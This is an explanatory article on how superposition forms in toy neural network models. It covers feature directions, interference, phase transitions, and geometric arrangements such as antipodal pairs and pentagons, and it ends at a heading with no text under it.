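# How superposition forms during training

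## What is superposition, and how can one watch it form?

A layer of a neural network turns each input into m numbers, called activations, which together define an arrow in m-dimensional space. Superposition occurs when a network represents more than m separate properties of its inputs in this space by giving them overlapping directions. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Researchers kept finding single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and overlapping directions could explain why. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave what they believed to be the first unambiguous demonstration, using networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

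### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues listed three candidates: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter defines the features.

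If the representation is linear, each feature i has its own direction W_i in the activation space. The activations are then the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value x_i of its feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

The classic evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". But one direction per feature is a simplification. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes quantities in language models that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that take up several dimensions.

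The dot product of h with W_i gives a reading of feature i. If W_i has length 1 and is perpendicular to every other feature's direction, the reading is exactly x_i. If W_i is not perpendicular to W_j, an active feature j adds x_j(W_i·W_j) to the reading, and this added term is called interference. An m-dimensional space can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that gives directions to more than m features must have some interference.

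No linear readout can perfectly recover all n features from m dimensions when m is less than n. Reading them out with a linear map V multiplies the input by VᵀW, whose rank is at most m, whereas perfect recovery needs the n × n identity matrix, whose rank is n. For independent features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the total error is at least n − m times the variance of one feature, for any W and V. With two features and one dimension, for example, the network can store one feature and lose the other completely, or it can store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, from which the best linear readout explains exactly half the variance of each. The total loss is the same in both cases. When the features differ in importance, a linear network keeps the m most important ones on perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

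Sparse features escape the limit if the readout is nonlinear. The lower the probability p that a feature is active, the sparser it is. If h is still x₁ − x₂ and the feature values are never negative, we can read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both readings are exactly right when only one feature is active. When both are active, their values cancel and the readings are wrong. For independent features this happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand at p = 0.01. Three features can share a plane in the same way, with their directions 120° apart. One active feature contributes −1/2 of its value to each of the other two readings, and the ReLU sets those negative readings to zero. But if all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish the result from an input with no active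 features.

Larger spaces have more room than these small cases suggest, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But Lawrence Chan (2024) points out in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* that many tiny overlaps still add up to a large error if many features are active together, so accounts of superposition need both the geometry and the sparsity.

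### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a network solely to compress n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each x_i is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a choice of distribution they describe as arbitrary. (They write S for 1 − p, so the axis marked 1 − S in their plots is p.) In the basic version, the features are independent.

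The network computes

h = Wx, then x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction W_i. The network compresses the input with W and reconstructs it with the transpose of W. These tied weights make it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b has one entry per feature. For a feature that the network does not represent, a positive bias outputs the feature's average value, which is the best available guess. For features whose directions overlap, a negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

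Training minimises the importance-weighted squared error, summed over the inputs x and the features i:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The importance I_i is a fixed multiplier that sets how much an error on feature i counts. In one of the basic experiments, with n = 20 and m = 5, each feature's importance is 0.7 times that of the feature before it. The same paper also trains a linear baseline, identical except that it lacks the ReLU.

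Later papers change these ingredients in ways that matter when comparing results. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, give all features equal importance and draw the active values from between 0 and 2. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, take sparsity to the extreme, with exactly one feature active in every input. Active features therefore never collide, and the average loss can be written as an explicit formula.

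### Training and the loss curve

Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step, it computes the loss on some inputs and the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Guo and colleagues ran 30,000 steps in their experiments. The loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps. Where the curve stays flat for a while, the weights are usually near a critical point, a setting at which the gradient is zero. A critical point may be a minimum or a saddle, where moving in some direction still lowers the loss.

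Because each training step uses only the slope at the current weights, a run can end in an arrangement that doesn't have the lowest possible loss. This happens often enough in the toy model that, with two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss to get clean results. Whether an arrangement has the lowest loss is therefore a separate question from whether training reaches it.

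### Measuring overlap along a run

One can watch superposition form by plotting the matrix WᵀW during training. The individual entries of W mean little here, because rotating all the columns together changes them but leaves WᵀW, and therefore the network's output, the same. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared lengths ||W_i||², and the entry in row i and column j is the overlap W_i·W_j. In a network without superposition, WᵀW has ones on the diagonal for at most m features and zeros everywhere else.

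The length ||W_i|| is about 1 if the network represents feature i and about 0 if it does not. It can exceed 1 because a negative bias that cuts off interference also shrinks the signal, and longer vectors make up for this. In the pentagon of five features that Chen and colleagues analyse, the lengths are 1.17 and the biases −0.28. The sum of all the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. To see whether feature i shares its dimension with other features, Elhage and colleagues project the other features' vectors onto its direction and compute Σ_{j≠i}(Ŵ_i·W_j)², where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The sum is zero if the feature has a dimension to itself.

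Feature dimensionality combines length and overlap in one number, the share of a dimension that a feature gets:

D_i = ||W_i||² / Σ_j(Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here the sum runs over all features, including i, whose own term is ||W_i||². Three cases show how it behaves.

- **A feature orthogonal to all others.** Every term except its own is zero, so D_i = ||W_i||²/||W_i||² = 1.
- **An antipodal pair**, two features stored as exactly opposite directions of the same length ℓ. The partner adds a second ℓ² to the denominator, and D_i = ℓ²/(ℓ² + ℓ²) = 1/2.
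- **A regular pentagon**, five directions of length ℓ evenly spaced in a plane. Seen from any one of them, two of the others stand at 72° and two at 144°. The squared cosines are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is ℓ²(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2.5ℓ², and D_i = 2/5.

Two features with a share of 1/2 each fill one dimension, and five with a share of 2/5 each fill two. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) uses a quantity called capacity, which Shi and colleagues show is equal to D_i. Multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by ||W_i||² gives the capacity formula. The sum of D_i over all features cannot exceed m.

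D_i has an important weakness when used to watch a run from the beginning. It depends on the vectors' relative lengths but not their overall size, so a network has fractional dimensionalities before it has learned anything. For example, suppose 400 features in 30 dimensions, the size of one of the 2022 experiments, start with random directions and equal lengths. The squared cosine between any two vectors averages 1/30, so every feature starts with D_i near 1/(1 + 399/30), or 0.07, whether the vectors have length 1 or 0.001.

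Superposition requires more than overlap. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition from Prieto and colleagues, under which each feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. If the decoder is the network's own ReLU readout, a network with tiny random weights meets the overlap condition but fails the recovery condition. Superposition has formed when the vectors have grown to a useful length and their overlaps have settled into a pattern that lets the readout recover the features, so plots of a run need to show the lengths and the loss alongside the dimensionalities.

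### Superposition is not the same as polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and such neurons are common. Chan cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons. Some of the other neurons may not be polysemantic, but neurons with one clear meaning are plainly the exception. Superposition is one hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

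If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) gives a simple example, a layer of 100 neurons in which each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. But neurons can also respond to more than one feature without superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation makes each neuron respond to only one feature again.

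Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. Training may stop at a good solution that happens to mix unrelated features, or one neuron may represent a blend of two features that usually occur together. Chan gives the example of a small network that approximates the product of two numbers x and y using x + y and x − y. Someone looking for "x neurons" and "y neurons" would find only mixtures, even though the network has ample capacity to represent the two numbers separately. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that the random starting weights can also leave several features on one neuron, even in a network wide enough to give every feature its own.

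The basic toy model has no activation function in its hidden layer, so any rotation of the hidden space's axes works equally well, and the question about neurons does not arise. This is one reason to state the measures above in terms of directions.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Papers on superposition use "phase transition" or "phase change" for three different events, and a good deal of confusion follows from running them together.

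A phase change of the optimum occurs when varying a property of the data or the network changes which arrangement has the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features in two dimensions, each active with probability 0.05, for which the best arrangement is a pentagon. They then made one feature rarer. At first the pentagon only deforms, but when that feature becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switches to two antipodal pairs, with the fifth feature dropped. Each setting of the data has its own separately trained networks, so this switch does not happen during training. Guo and colleagues report a transition of the same kind, in which the trained solution goes from representing some of the features to representing all of them as the network gets wider.

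In a dynamical transition, the weights stay near one critical point for a while and then move close to another within a single training run, so the loss plateaus and then drops. Chen and colleagues trained networks with six features and two hidden dimensions, starting them close to a square arrangement to make these transitions easy to observe. In some runs, the loss stays level while four features form a square, then falls as a fifth joins them to make a pentagon.

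In a Bayesian phase transition, most of the posterior probability shifts from one region of weights to another as the number of training examples, T, grows. The posterior distribution assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given a prior and the T examples, so no training run is involved. For the same six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that the posterior shifts from pentagons to hexagons at between 600 and 700 examples. The hexagon has the lower loss (0.048 against 0.069), but with few examples the pentagon has more of the probability, because the weights around it can vary in more ways with almost no increase in loss (the local learning coefficient measures this).

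Chen and colleagues write that there is no necessary relation between transitions of the posterior and transitions during training. For example, they never saw a training run move between the pentagon and the hexagon, though they allow that it may happen rarely. The two regions may be too far apart, or the loss barrier between them too high, for gradient descent to cross.

### What the 2022 paper left open

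Elhage and colleagues focused mainly on networks that had finished training, and called their few pages on learning dynamics "a brief detour". In one of the runs they described, the dimensionalities of several features jumped and traded places as the loss dropped. They also asked whether networks use superposition from early in training or only later, once fitting in more features becomes difficult, but left that question to others. They expected superposition itself to occur in real networks, but called their results on geometry and learning dynamics "much more uncertain". Later work has studied the timing directly. For example, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compares how features emerge with and without overlap.

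## When does it pay a network to overlap two features?

Giving a feature a direction lowers the network's error on that feature. Elhage and colleagues call this gain feature benefit. But any overlap with other directions adds interference, and in a linear network this always cancels the benefit of representing extra features. With a ReLU on the output, much of the interference disappears when features are sparse, so overlapping them starts to reduce the total error.

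### The linear network

Consider the toy model without its ReLU and bias, and suppose for now that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The output for feature j is then

x'_j = ||W_j||²x_j + Σ_{i≠j}(W_i·W_j)x_i

Subtracting this from x_j, squaring and averaging leaves no cross terms, because the features are uncorrelated. Adding up the features, each weighted by its importance, gives

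L ~ Σ_i I_i(1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_i·W_j)²

The first sum is the feature benefit term, which falls to zero as a feature's vector grows to length 1. The second sum is interference. Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from a result in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies linear networks with separate weights for compression and reconstruction.

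Gradient descent moves each vector against the gradient of L. If all importances are 1, the push on W_i is

4(1 − ||W_i||²)W_i − 4Σ_{j≠i}(W_i·W_j)W_j

The first part lengthens W_i until it reaches length 1. The second turns W_i towards a right angle with every other vector W_j, moving it away from W_j if the angle between them is acute and towards W_j if it is obtuse. Saxe and colleagues describe the corresponding forces in their networks as cooperation between the two layers' weights for the same feature and competition between the weights for different features. The loss squares the overlaps, so two opposite directions interfere exactly as much as two identical ones.

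With two equally important features in one dimension, W is just a pair of numbers [w₁, w₂], and the loss simplifies to

L = (w₁² + w₂² − 1)² + 1

The loss is never below 1. Storing only the first feature, W = [1, 0], gives a loss of 1. The antipodal pair W = [1, −1] has a loss of 2. Shortening the pair to [0.71, −0.71] reduces the loss to 1, so overlap can match the loss from dropping a feature but can't lower it further.

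The same is true for any n and m. The loss is the importance-weighted squared distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix, and WᵀW has rank at most m. The Eckart–Young theorem on low-rank approximation implies that the smallest possible loss is the sum of the n − m smallest importances. A network reaches this minimum by keeping only the m most important features, in perpendicular directions. Overlapping solutions reach the same loss only if some features are equally important.

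Sparsity doesn't change which arrangement of features is best for a linear network. If the features are sparse and non-negative, a bias can absorb their averages, and the loss becomes the formula above times the variance of a feature. Changing p therefore multiplies every arrangement's loss by the same factor. The tutorial notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* shows this with two features in one dimension. With importances of 1 and 0.1, the trained linear network represented the important feature in its one dimension and used the bias to output the average of the other, at both p = 1 and p = 0.2. With equal importances and p = 0.2, different runs ended at quite different weights, which the notebook attributes partly to local minima. The formula suggests a simpler reason, that all weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1 give the same loss.

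### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU in place, the loss no longer depends only on the variances and the overlaps. It matters which features are active together. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the loss by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ

Here L_k is the loss on inputs with exactly k active features, summed over all the ways of choosing them. When p is small enough, the first two terms dominate. With five features and p = 0.05, for example, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and only 2% have more. (With 400 features at the same p, an average input has 20 active features, so how small p must be depends on n.)

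L₀ is the loss on an input of all zeros, where the output for feature i is ReLU(b_i). It only penalises positive biases. L₁ contains the same two forces as the linear loss:

L₁ = Σ_i ∫₀¹ I_i(x − ReLU(||W_i||²x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ I_j ReLU((W_i·W_j)x + b_j)² dx

The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the false output it causes on the inactive ones. If W_i·W_j is negative and b_j is zero or below, the quantity inside the second ReLU is never positive, so the false output is zero. Negative interference therefore adds no loss as long as only one feature is active. The linear penalty was symmetric around a right angle, but this one is zero for all obtuse angles, which allow many more arrangements of vectors than right angles do.

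Positive overlaps still cause error, which a negative bias can reduce. If the vectors for features i and j both have length 1 and W_i·W_j = c, with c above zero, then without a bias, an active feature i produces a false output of cx on feature j, and the average squared error is c²/3. A bias of −c/(1 − c) removes the false output, provided that the network also raises the squared lengths to 1/(1 − c), so that a feature at full strength still gives an output of 1. However, weaker activations then come out too small, and activations below c vanish. The average squared error from this is also c²/3, but it stays the same however many neighbours the feature has at that overlap. The bias therefore leaves the total error unchanged with one such neighbour and halves it with two.

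In a regular pentagon, only a feature's two nearest neighbours cause positive interference, with c = 0.31. Removing all of this interference would take a bias of −0.45. Chen and colleagues' pentagon has a bias of −0.28, which leaves a little interference but distorts the active feature less.

When two or more features are active, interference reaches the outputs of active features, where the ReLU can't simply discard it, and contributions from several features add up. Elhage and colleagues observe that trained networks often arrange features so that each overlaps with only a few others. This makes interference between active features rarer and gives L₁ more weight relative to the remaining terms.

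All of this depends on the loss counting errors on inactive features. The LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* changes the loss to score only the reconstruction of active features, which removes the second sum in L₁. The post reports that dozens of features then fit into two dimensions, but it is based on only about 30 hours of work and says its findings should not be treated with confidence.

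### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case in which overlap can help has two features and one hidden dimension. Let the importances be 1 and I, with I at most 1, and let each active value be uniform between 0 and 1. We can calculate the exact loss for two fixed candidates.

**Drop the second feature.** With W = [1, 0], the first feature comes through perfectly. The bias outputs the second feature's average, p/2, so the remaining error is that feature's variance. Its mean square is p/3 and the square of its mean is p²/4, so the loss is

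I(p/3 − p²/4)

Guo and colleagues give the same expression for a general distribution: p times the mean square of the active values, minus p² times the square of their mean.

**Store an antipodal pair.** With W = [1, −1] and zero biases, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). As before, these are wrong only when both features are active. If x₁ is then the larger value, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so each of them is wrong by x₂. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p². The loss is

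(1 + I)p²/6

The pair has the lower loss when (1 + I)p²/6 < I(p/3 − p²/4), which rearranges to

p < 4I/(5I + 2)

For two equally important features the boundary is 4/7, or about 0.57. The losses on either side of it look like this:

| p | Second feature dropped | Antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.3 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

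When features are rare, the loss from dropping one is proportional to p, because the network makes a large error whenever that feature is active. If the network overlaps two features instead, it makes an error only when both are active, so the loss is proportional to p². However unimportant the second feature is, there is therefore some p below which storing it gives a lower loss than dropping it. This boundary is 0.16 at I = 0.1 and about 0.02 at I = 0.01. The loss from dropping a feature falls as p rises above 2/3, because a feature that is nearly always active varies less and its average is a better guess. If the second feature is the more important one, the alternative to overlapping is to drop the first, and the boundary becomes 4/(2I + 5).

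The boundary depends on what we allow the candidates to do. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* uses a network without biases, in which a dropped feature outputs zero instead of its average. Dropping a feature then gives a loss of Ip/3, and the pair has a lower loss whenever p is below 2I/(1 + I), which is any p below 1 when the importances are equal.

Letting the pair adjust its weights also moves the boundary. Take W = [0.71, −0.71] with both biases at p/2. Without the ReLU, this is one of the linear solutions that tie with dropping a feature. The ReLU replaces any negative output with zero, which can only bring it closer to the true, non-negative value. So when the features are equally important, some opposed arrangement is at least as good as dropping a feature at *every* p, even above 4/7. The 4/7 boundary applies to opposed vectors of full length, which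 do worse than dropping a feature above it. The adjustment makes little difference when features are sparse. At p = 0.1, choosing the best length for the pair lowers its loss by only about 0.00001.

Trained networks agree with the calculation at low p and at p = 1. In *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a ReLU network trained at p = 0.2, where 96% of inputs have at most one active feature, learned weights of opposite sign. At p = 1, it learned a solution like the linear network's, in which the direction of W differs from run to run.

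### The trained phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped the whole range by training networks with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second, "extra" feature's importance from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 to 0.01. At each grid point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then coloured the point by the length of the extra feature's vector and how much it overlapped with the other feature's vector.

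The network could leave out the extra feature, store it in superposition, or give it the only dimension and leave out the first feature. Superposition appeared only where features were sparse. Elhage and colleagues set the diagram from trained networks beside a theoretical one, which shows the best of three fixed candidate weight vectors, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], at each point. They report an abrupt change between arrangements in both diagrams.

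The blog post repeated the comparison with its bias-free network. The diagram from the trained networks was noisy, and the author judged that the theoretical diagram did not match it perfectly but was "not too far off". Some noise is to be expected, because only the worst of ten networks is discarded before averaging. If two or three runs ended in a poor arrangement, the average still includes some of them.

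For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues described each theoretical candidate by the combination of features that W cannot detect:

- If W maps [0, 0, 1] to zero, the network ignores the extra feature.
- If W maps [1, 0, 0] to zero, it ignores one of the two ordinary features.
- If W maps [0, 1, 1] to zero, then W₂ + W₃ = 0, which makes the extra feature and an ordinary one an antipodal pair.
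- If W maps [1, 1, 0] to zero, the two ordinary features form the pair and the extra feature has a dimension to itself.

We can compare these with the fixed-weight losses from the previous case. If the extra feature is less important than the others, the choice is again between dropping it and pairing it, with the same boundary at 4I/(5I + 2). If it is more important, pairing the two ordinary features gives a loss of p²/3, which is less than the (1 + I)p²/6 from any pair that includes the extra feature, so the extra feature gets its own dimension at every p. In the one-dimensional case, it had to share once p was low enough because no other pair was possible. Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, in which all three features share the plane, so their theoretical diagram cannot show where that arrangement would be best.

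*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* trained a slightly larger version of the same model, with six features, and varied the importance of one. With five hidden dimensions, a feature far more important than the rest did not share a dimension. With three, it stayed in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other feature. This is probably because six features fit exactly into three dimensions as antipodal pairs, and giving one feature its own dimension would leave only two for the other five. The diagrams also show a large region where the feature's share of a dimension stays close to 1/2, the value for an antipodal pair.

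### Why the change is abrupt

At each p, the lowest achievable loss is the smallest of the candidates' losses. In the equal-importance example, the pair's loss becomes smaller than the loss from dropping a feature as p falls past 4/7. The two loss curves cross there with different slopes, 0.38 for the pair and 0.05 for dropping a feature, so the lowest loss is continuous but its first derivative jumps. Physicists call this a first-order transition. The best weights also jump, with w₂ going straight from 0 to −1.

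Elhage and colleagues confirmed the crossing analytically for their theoretical model. They use "phase change" loosely to mean any discontinuous change, rather than in the strict physical sense of one that arises only in an infinitely large system.

The crossing of two fixed candidates is by itself weak evidence about trained networks. Neither candidate can deform into the other, so comparing them always produces a jump. If the weights are free to vary, the best arrangement could in principle shift smoothly from one to the other. A real first-order change requires both arrangements to exist as separate solutions on either side of the crossing.

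The switch from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs in the experiment with five features in two dimensions is more direct evidence of this. Because some runs ended in the worse arrangement, Elhage and colleagues could see the loss curves for both arrangements cross.

Other models and sizes give a different picture. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* solves a related model exactly, in which a network must compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i². For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

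L = (k − 1)Σ_i(||W_i||² − v_i)² + 2Σ_{i≠j}(W_i·W_j)²

This is again feature benefit plus interference. The kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature, grows as features become sparser. For active values spread evenly around zero, k = 9/(5p). Negative overlaps cause interference in this model because the interference term squares them. Sparsity encourages sharing in another way, by giving feature benefit more weight.

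The paper explains the result in terms of marginal returns. If each extra fraction of a dimension reduces a feature's error by less than the last, the best allocation divides the space among many features so that their marginal gains are equal. Returns diminish in this way when k is above 3. If returns increase instead, the best allocation gives some features a whole dimension and others nothing, so superposition never occurs. As a feature becomes more important, its share of a dimension therefore jumps from zero to one when features are dense, but rises smoothly when they are sparse. For six features in three dimensions at p = 0.1, the formulas give a partial share to a feature whose importance is between 0.18 and 2.1 times that of the others.

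Even in the ReLU model, Guo and colleagues found a continuous transition in wider networks, with the fraction of features represented rising to 1 without a jump when there are 10,000 features. The abrupt change is therefore well supported for small ReLU networks, but it does not hold for superposition in general.

### The best arrangement and the trained one

Training does not always reach the arrangement with the lowest loss, but a linear network has no worse minimum where training could get stuck. Saxe and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, explain that a linear network with m hidden units has many critical points, one family for each choice of m features to represent, and that all of them are saddles except the family that represents the m strongest features.

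The ReLU network has no such guarantee. Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to train with two hidden dimensions than with three. The formulas above also compare only finished arrangements. For example, a network with one hidden dimension whose two weights both start positive must move one of them through zero to form an antipodal pair, and the losses of the finished arrangements don't show whether gradient descent would move the weight that way.

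## How are many features arranged as sparsity and width change?

With two features and one dimension, a network can do little except drop one feature or store both in opposite directions. Hundreds of features allow far more arrangements, but training produces only a few, regular ones in small networks. In very large networks, the feature directions are closer to random.

### Fractions of a dimension

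Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. All features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and p varied between networks. The squared lengths ||W_i||² add up to roughly the number of represented features, so m/Σ||W_i||² approximates the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

As features become sparser and the network represents more of them, this average stays at 1 and then, over a wide range of p, at 1/2, rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 of its 400 features, in 30 antipodal pairs. The other 340 or so have vectors near zero, although nothing in the data distinguishes them from the stored ones. The total n hardly matters as long as it is much larger than m, and doubling m doubles the number of represented features.

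The feature dimensionalities D_i of single features cluster at a handful of fractions:

| D_i | Shape | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 |

Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them. Dropped features form another cluster at 0. There is no cluster at 1 because dense features don't get dimensions of their own. Instead, the network stores 30 arbitrary mixtures of them, much as a linear network would.

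A single network can combine several shapes in perpendicular subspaces. Five features in three dimensions, for example, can form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle has a 2/3 share of a dimension and each feature in the pair has 1/2, for a total of three dimensions. Equal shares would be 3/5 each, but the features in the trained networks have shares of 2/3 and 1/2 instead.

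Elhage and colleagues warned that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to the toy model.

### Packing points on a sphere

Suppose the network represents a fixed number of equally important features, all with length 1 and zero bias. On inputs with one active feature, the error on that feature is then constant, and the rest of the loss is proportional to

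Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i·W_j)²

Minimising this means spreading points far apart on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare it to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. The tetrahedron and the square antiprism are its solutions for four and eight points.

The repulsion between feature vectors, unlike that between electrons, vanishes once two vectors are at least 90° apart. A standard result in geometry is that m dimensions hold at most 2m vectors with no acute angle between any two, and that reaching 2m requires antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes. This probably explains much of the plateau at 1/2, since up to 2m features fit without positive interference and the next one has to create some. The vectors in triangles and tetrahedra also have only obtuse angles between them. Pentagons and square antiprisms contain acute angles, so they need negative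 biases and are worthwhile only when features are sparser.

Splitting the space into perpendicular subspaces also helps when several features are active, because features in different subspaces can't interfere with each other.

### When one feature is rarer than the rest

The regular shapes deform when features differ. In the pentagon of five features with p = 0.05, making one feature more common pushes its neighbours away. Making it rarer lets them move closer, until the arrangement switches to two antipodal pairs when the feature is about 2.5 times rarer.

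A rough calculation shows why the pairs take over. Let p₅ be the probability of the rare feature. Two full-length pairs with the fifth feature dropped have a loss of

2p²/3 + p₅/3 − p₅²/4

When all five features are equally common, the loss from arranging four features in pairs and dropping the fifth is 0.0177, and the dropped feature accounts for nine-tenths of it. When p₅ is 0.02, this loss falls to 0.0082. The pentagon's loss falls more slowly because the four common features keep interfering with each other however rare the fifth becomes, so the pairs must have the lower loss once the fifth is rare enough.

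### Features that occur together, or never together

Real features are rarely independent, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on two kinds of dependent features. In a correlated set, all the features are active or inactive together, though their values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

Anticorrelated features end up in opposite directions, because an antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active. If that never happens, the pair can share a dimension and still recover both features perfectly.

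Opposite directions are about the worst arrangement for correlated features, because the features cancel each other whenever they are active together. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles. In a larger network, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, each set formed a nearly perpendicular basis, and the overlaps were between the sets. If real networks do this too, methods that assume perpendicular features might work on a narrow slice of the data even though they fail on the whole, but this is still a conjecture.

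With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the six features can't all be at right angles to one another, and they formed a hexagon with correlated partners side by side. Positive overlap is less harmful between partners than between independent features, because an active feature can never produce a false output on an inactive partner.

When features become denser, the partners merge. Suppose a and b are always active together, with independent values between 0 and 1. If the model stores only their sum, it outputs (a + b)/2 for both, and the pair's total error is p/12. If it stores a perfectly and outputs zero for b, the error is p/3. So if the pair can have only one direction, the sum is a much better choice than either feature. Principal component analysis likewise keeps the combinations that vary most and discards the rest.

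In the experiment with three pairs, one pair had merged when p was between about 0.05 and 0.15, two pairs between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the solution was close to ordinary principal component analysis. Correlation therefore makes it harder to say which features a network represents, because some of its directions represent mixtures of features.

### Sharing out a fixed budget

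*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* treats the shares D_i as a budget that adds up to at most m. It assumes that a larger share for one feature never increases the loss, and that each way of dividing the budget corresponds to some weight matrix. In the best division, all features with a partial share have the same marginal gain, λ, as described earlier. A dropped feature (D_i = 0) would reduce the loss at a rate of λ or less if its share grew slightly, and a feature with its own dimension (D_i = 1) has a marginal gain of λ or more. These features stay at exactly 0 or 1 because a share can't go below 0 or above 1.

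For the quadratic model, in which a network computes Σ v_i x_i², the paper solves for the shares explicitly. When the kurtosis k is above 3,

D_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. A feature gets nothing if v_i is below 2λ/(k − 1), and a whole dimension if v_i is above λ. For p = 0.1, where k = 18, everything with an importance between 0.12λ and λ gets a partial share. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the shares add up to m.

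The paper also proves which weight matrices use the whole budget. Their vectors must fall into blocks that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and the vectors in each block must be spread evenly, meaning that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity there. A block of k equally long vectors in d dimensions therefore gives each feature a share of d/k, which explains fractions like 2/3 and 2/5.

The theorem allows blocks of any size. ReLU networks like those of Elhage and colleagues form many small blocks, whereas the quadratic model puts all its overlapping features into one large block. The paper tentatively attributes this difference to the kind of flexibility each network needs. A large block can divide its dimensions among its features in any proportions, but those proportions fix the relative lengths of the feature vectors. Small blocks must each fill a whole number of dimensions, but the network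 can scale the vectors in each block separately.

### Ten thousand identical features

Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU model at a much larger scale. They used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of Ē = np = 50 active in each input, and varied the width m. Every step used freshly sampled data, and extending some runs from 30,000 to 50,000 steps made no difference.

In narrow networks, the identical features split into two groups, one with vector lengths of order 1 and the other with lengths near zero. Within each group, the lengths were almost equal, and so were the biases. All the vectors had started with length 1, so training had shrunk those in the second group. Wider networks kept more features, and above a critical width m* they kept all of them, with vectors of about the same length.

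To count the represented features without choosing a cutoff, Guo and colleagues used the participation ratio

r = (Σ||W_i||²)² / Σ||W_i||⁴

If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. In every network r was larger than m, so superposition was present on both sides of the transition at m*. The two sides differ in whether the network leaves any features out.

### The random-projection approximation

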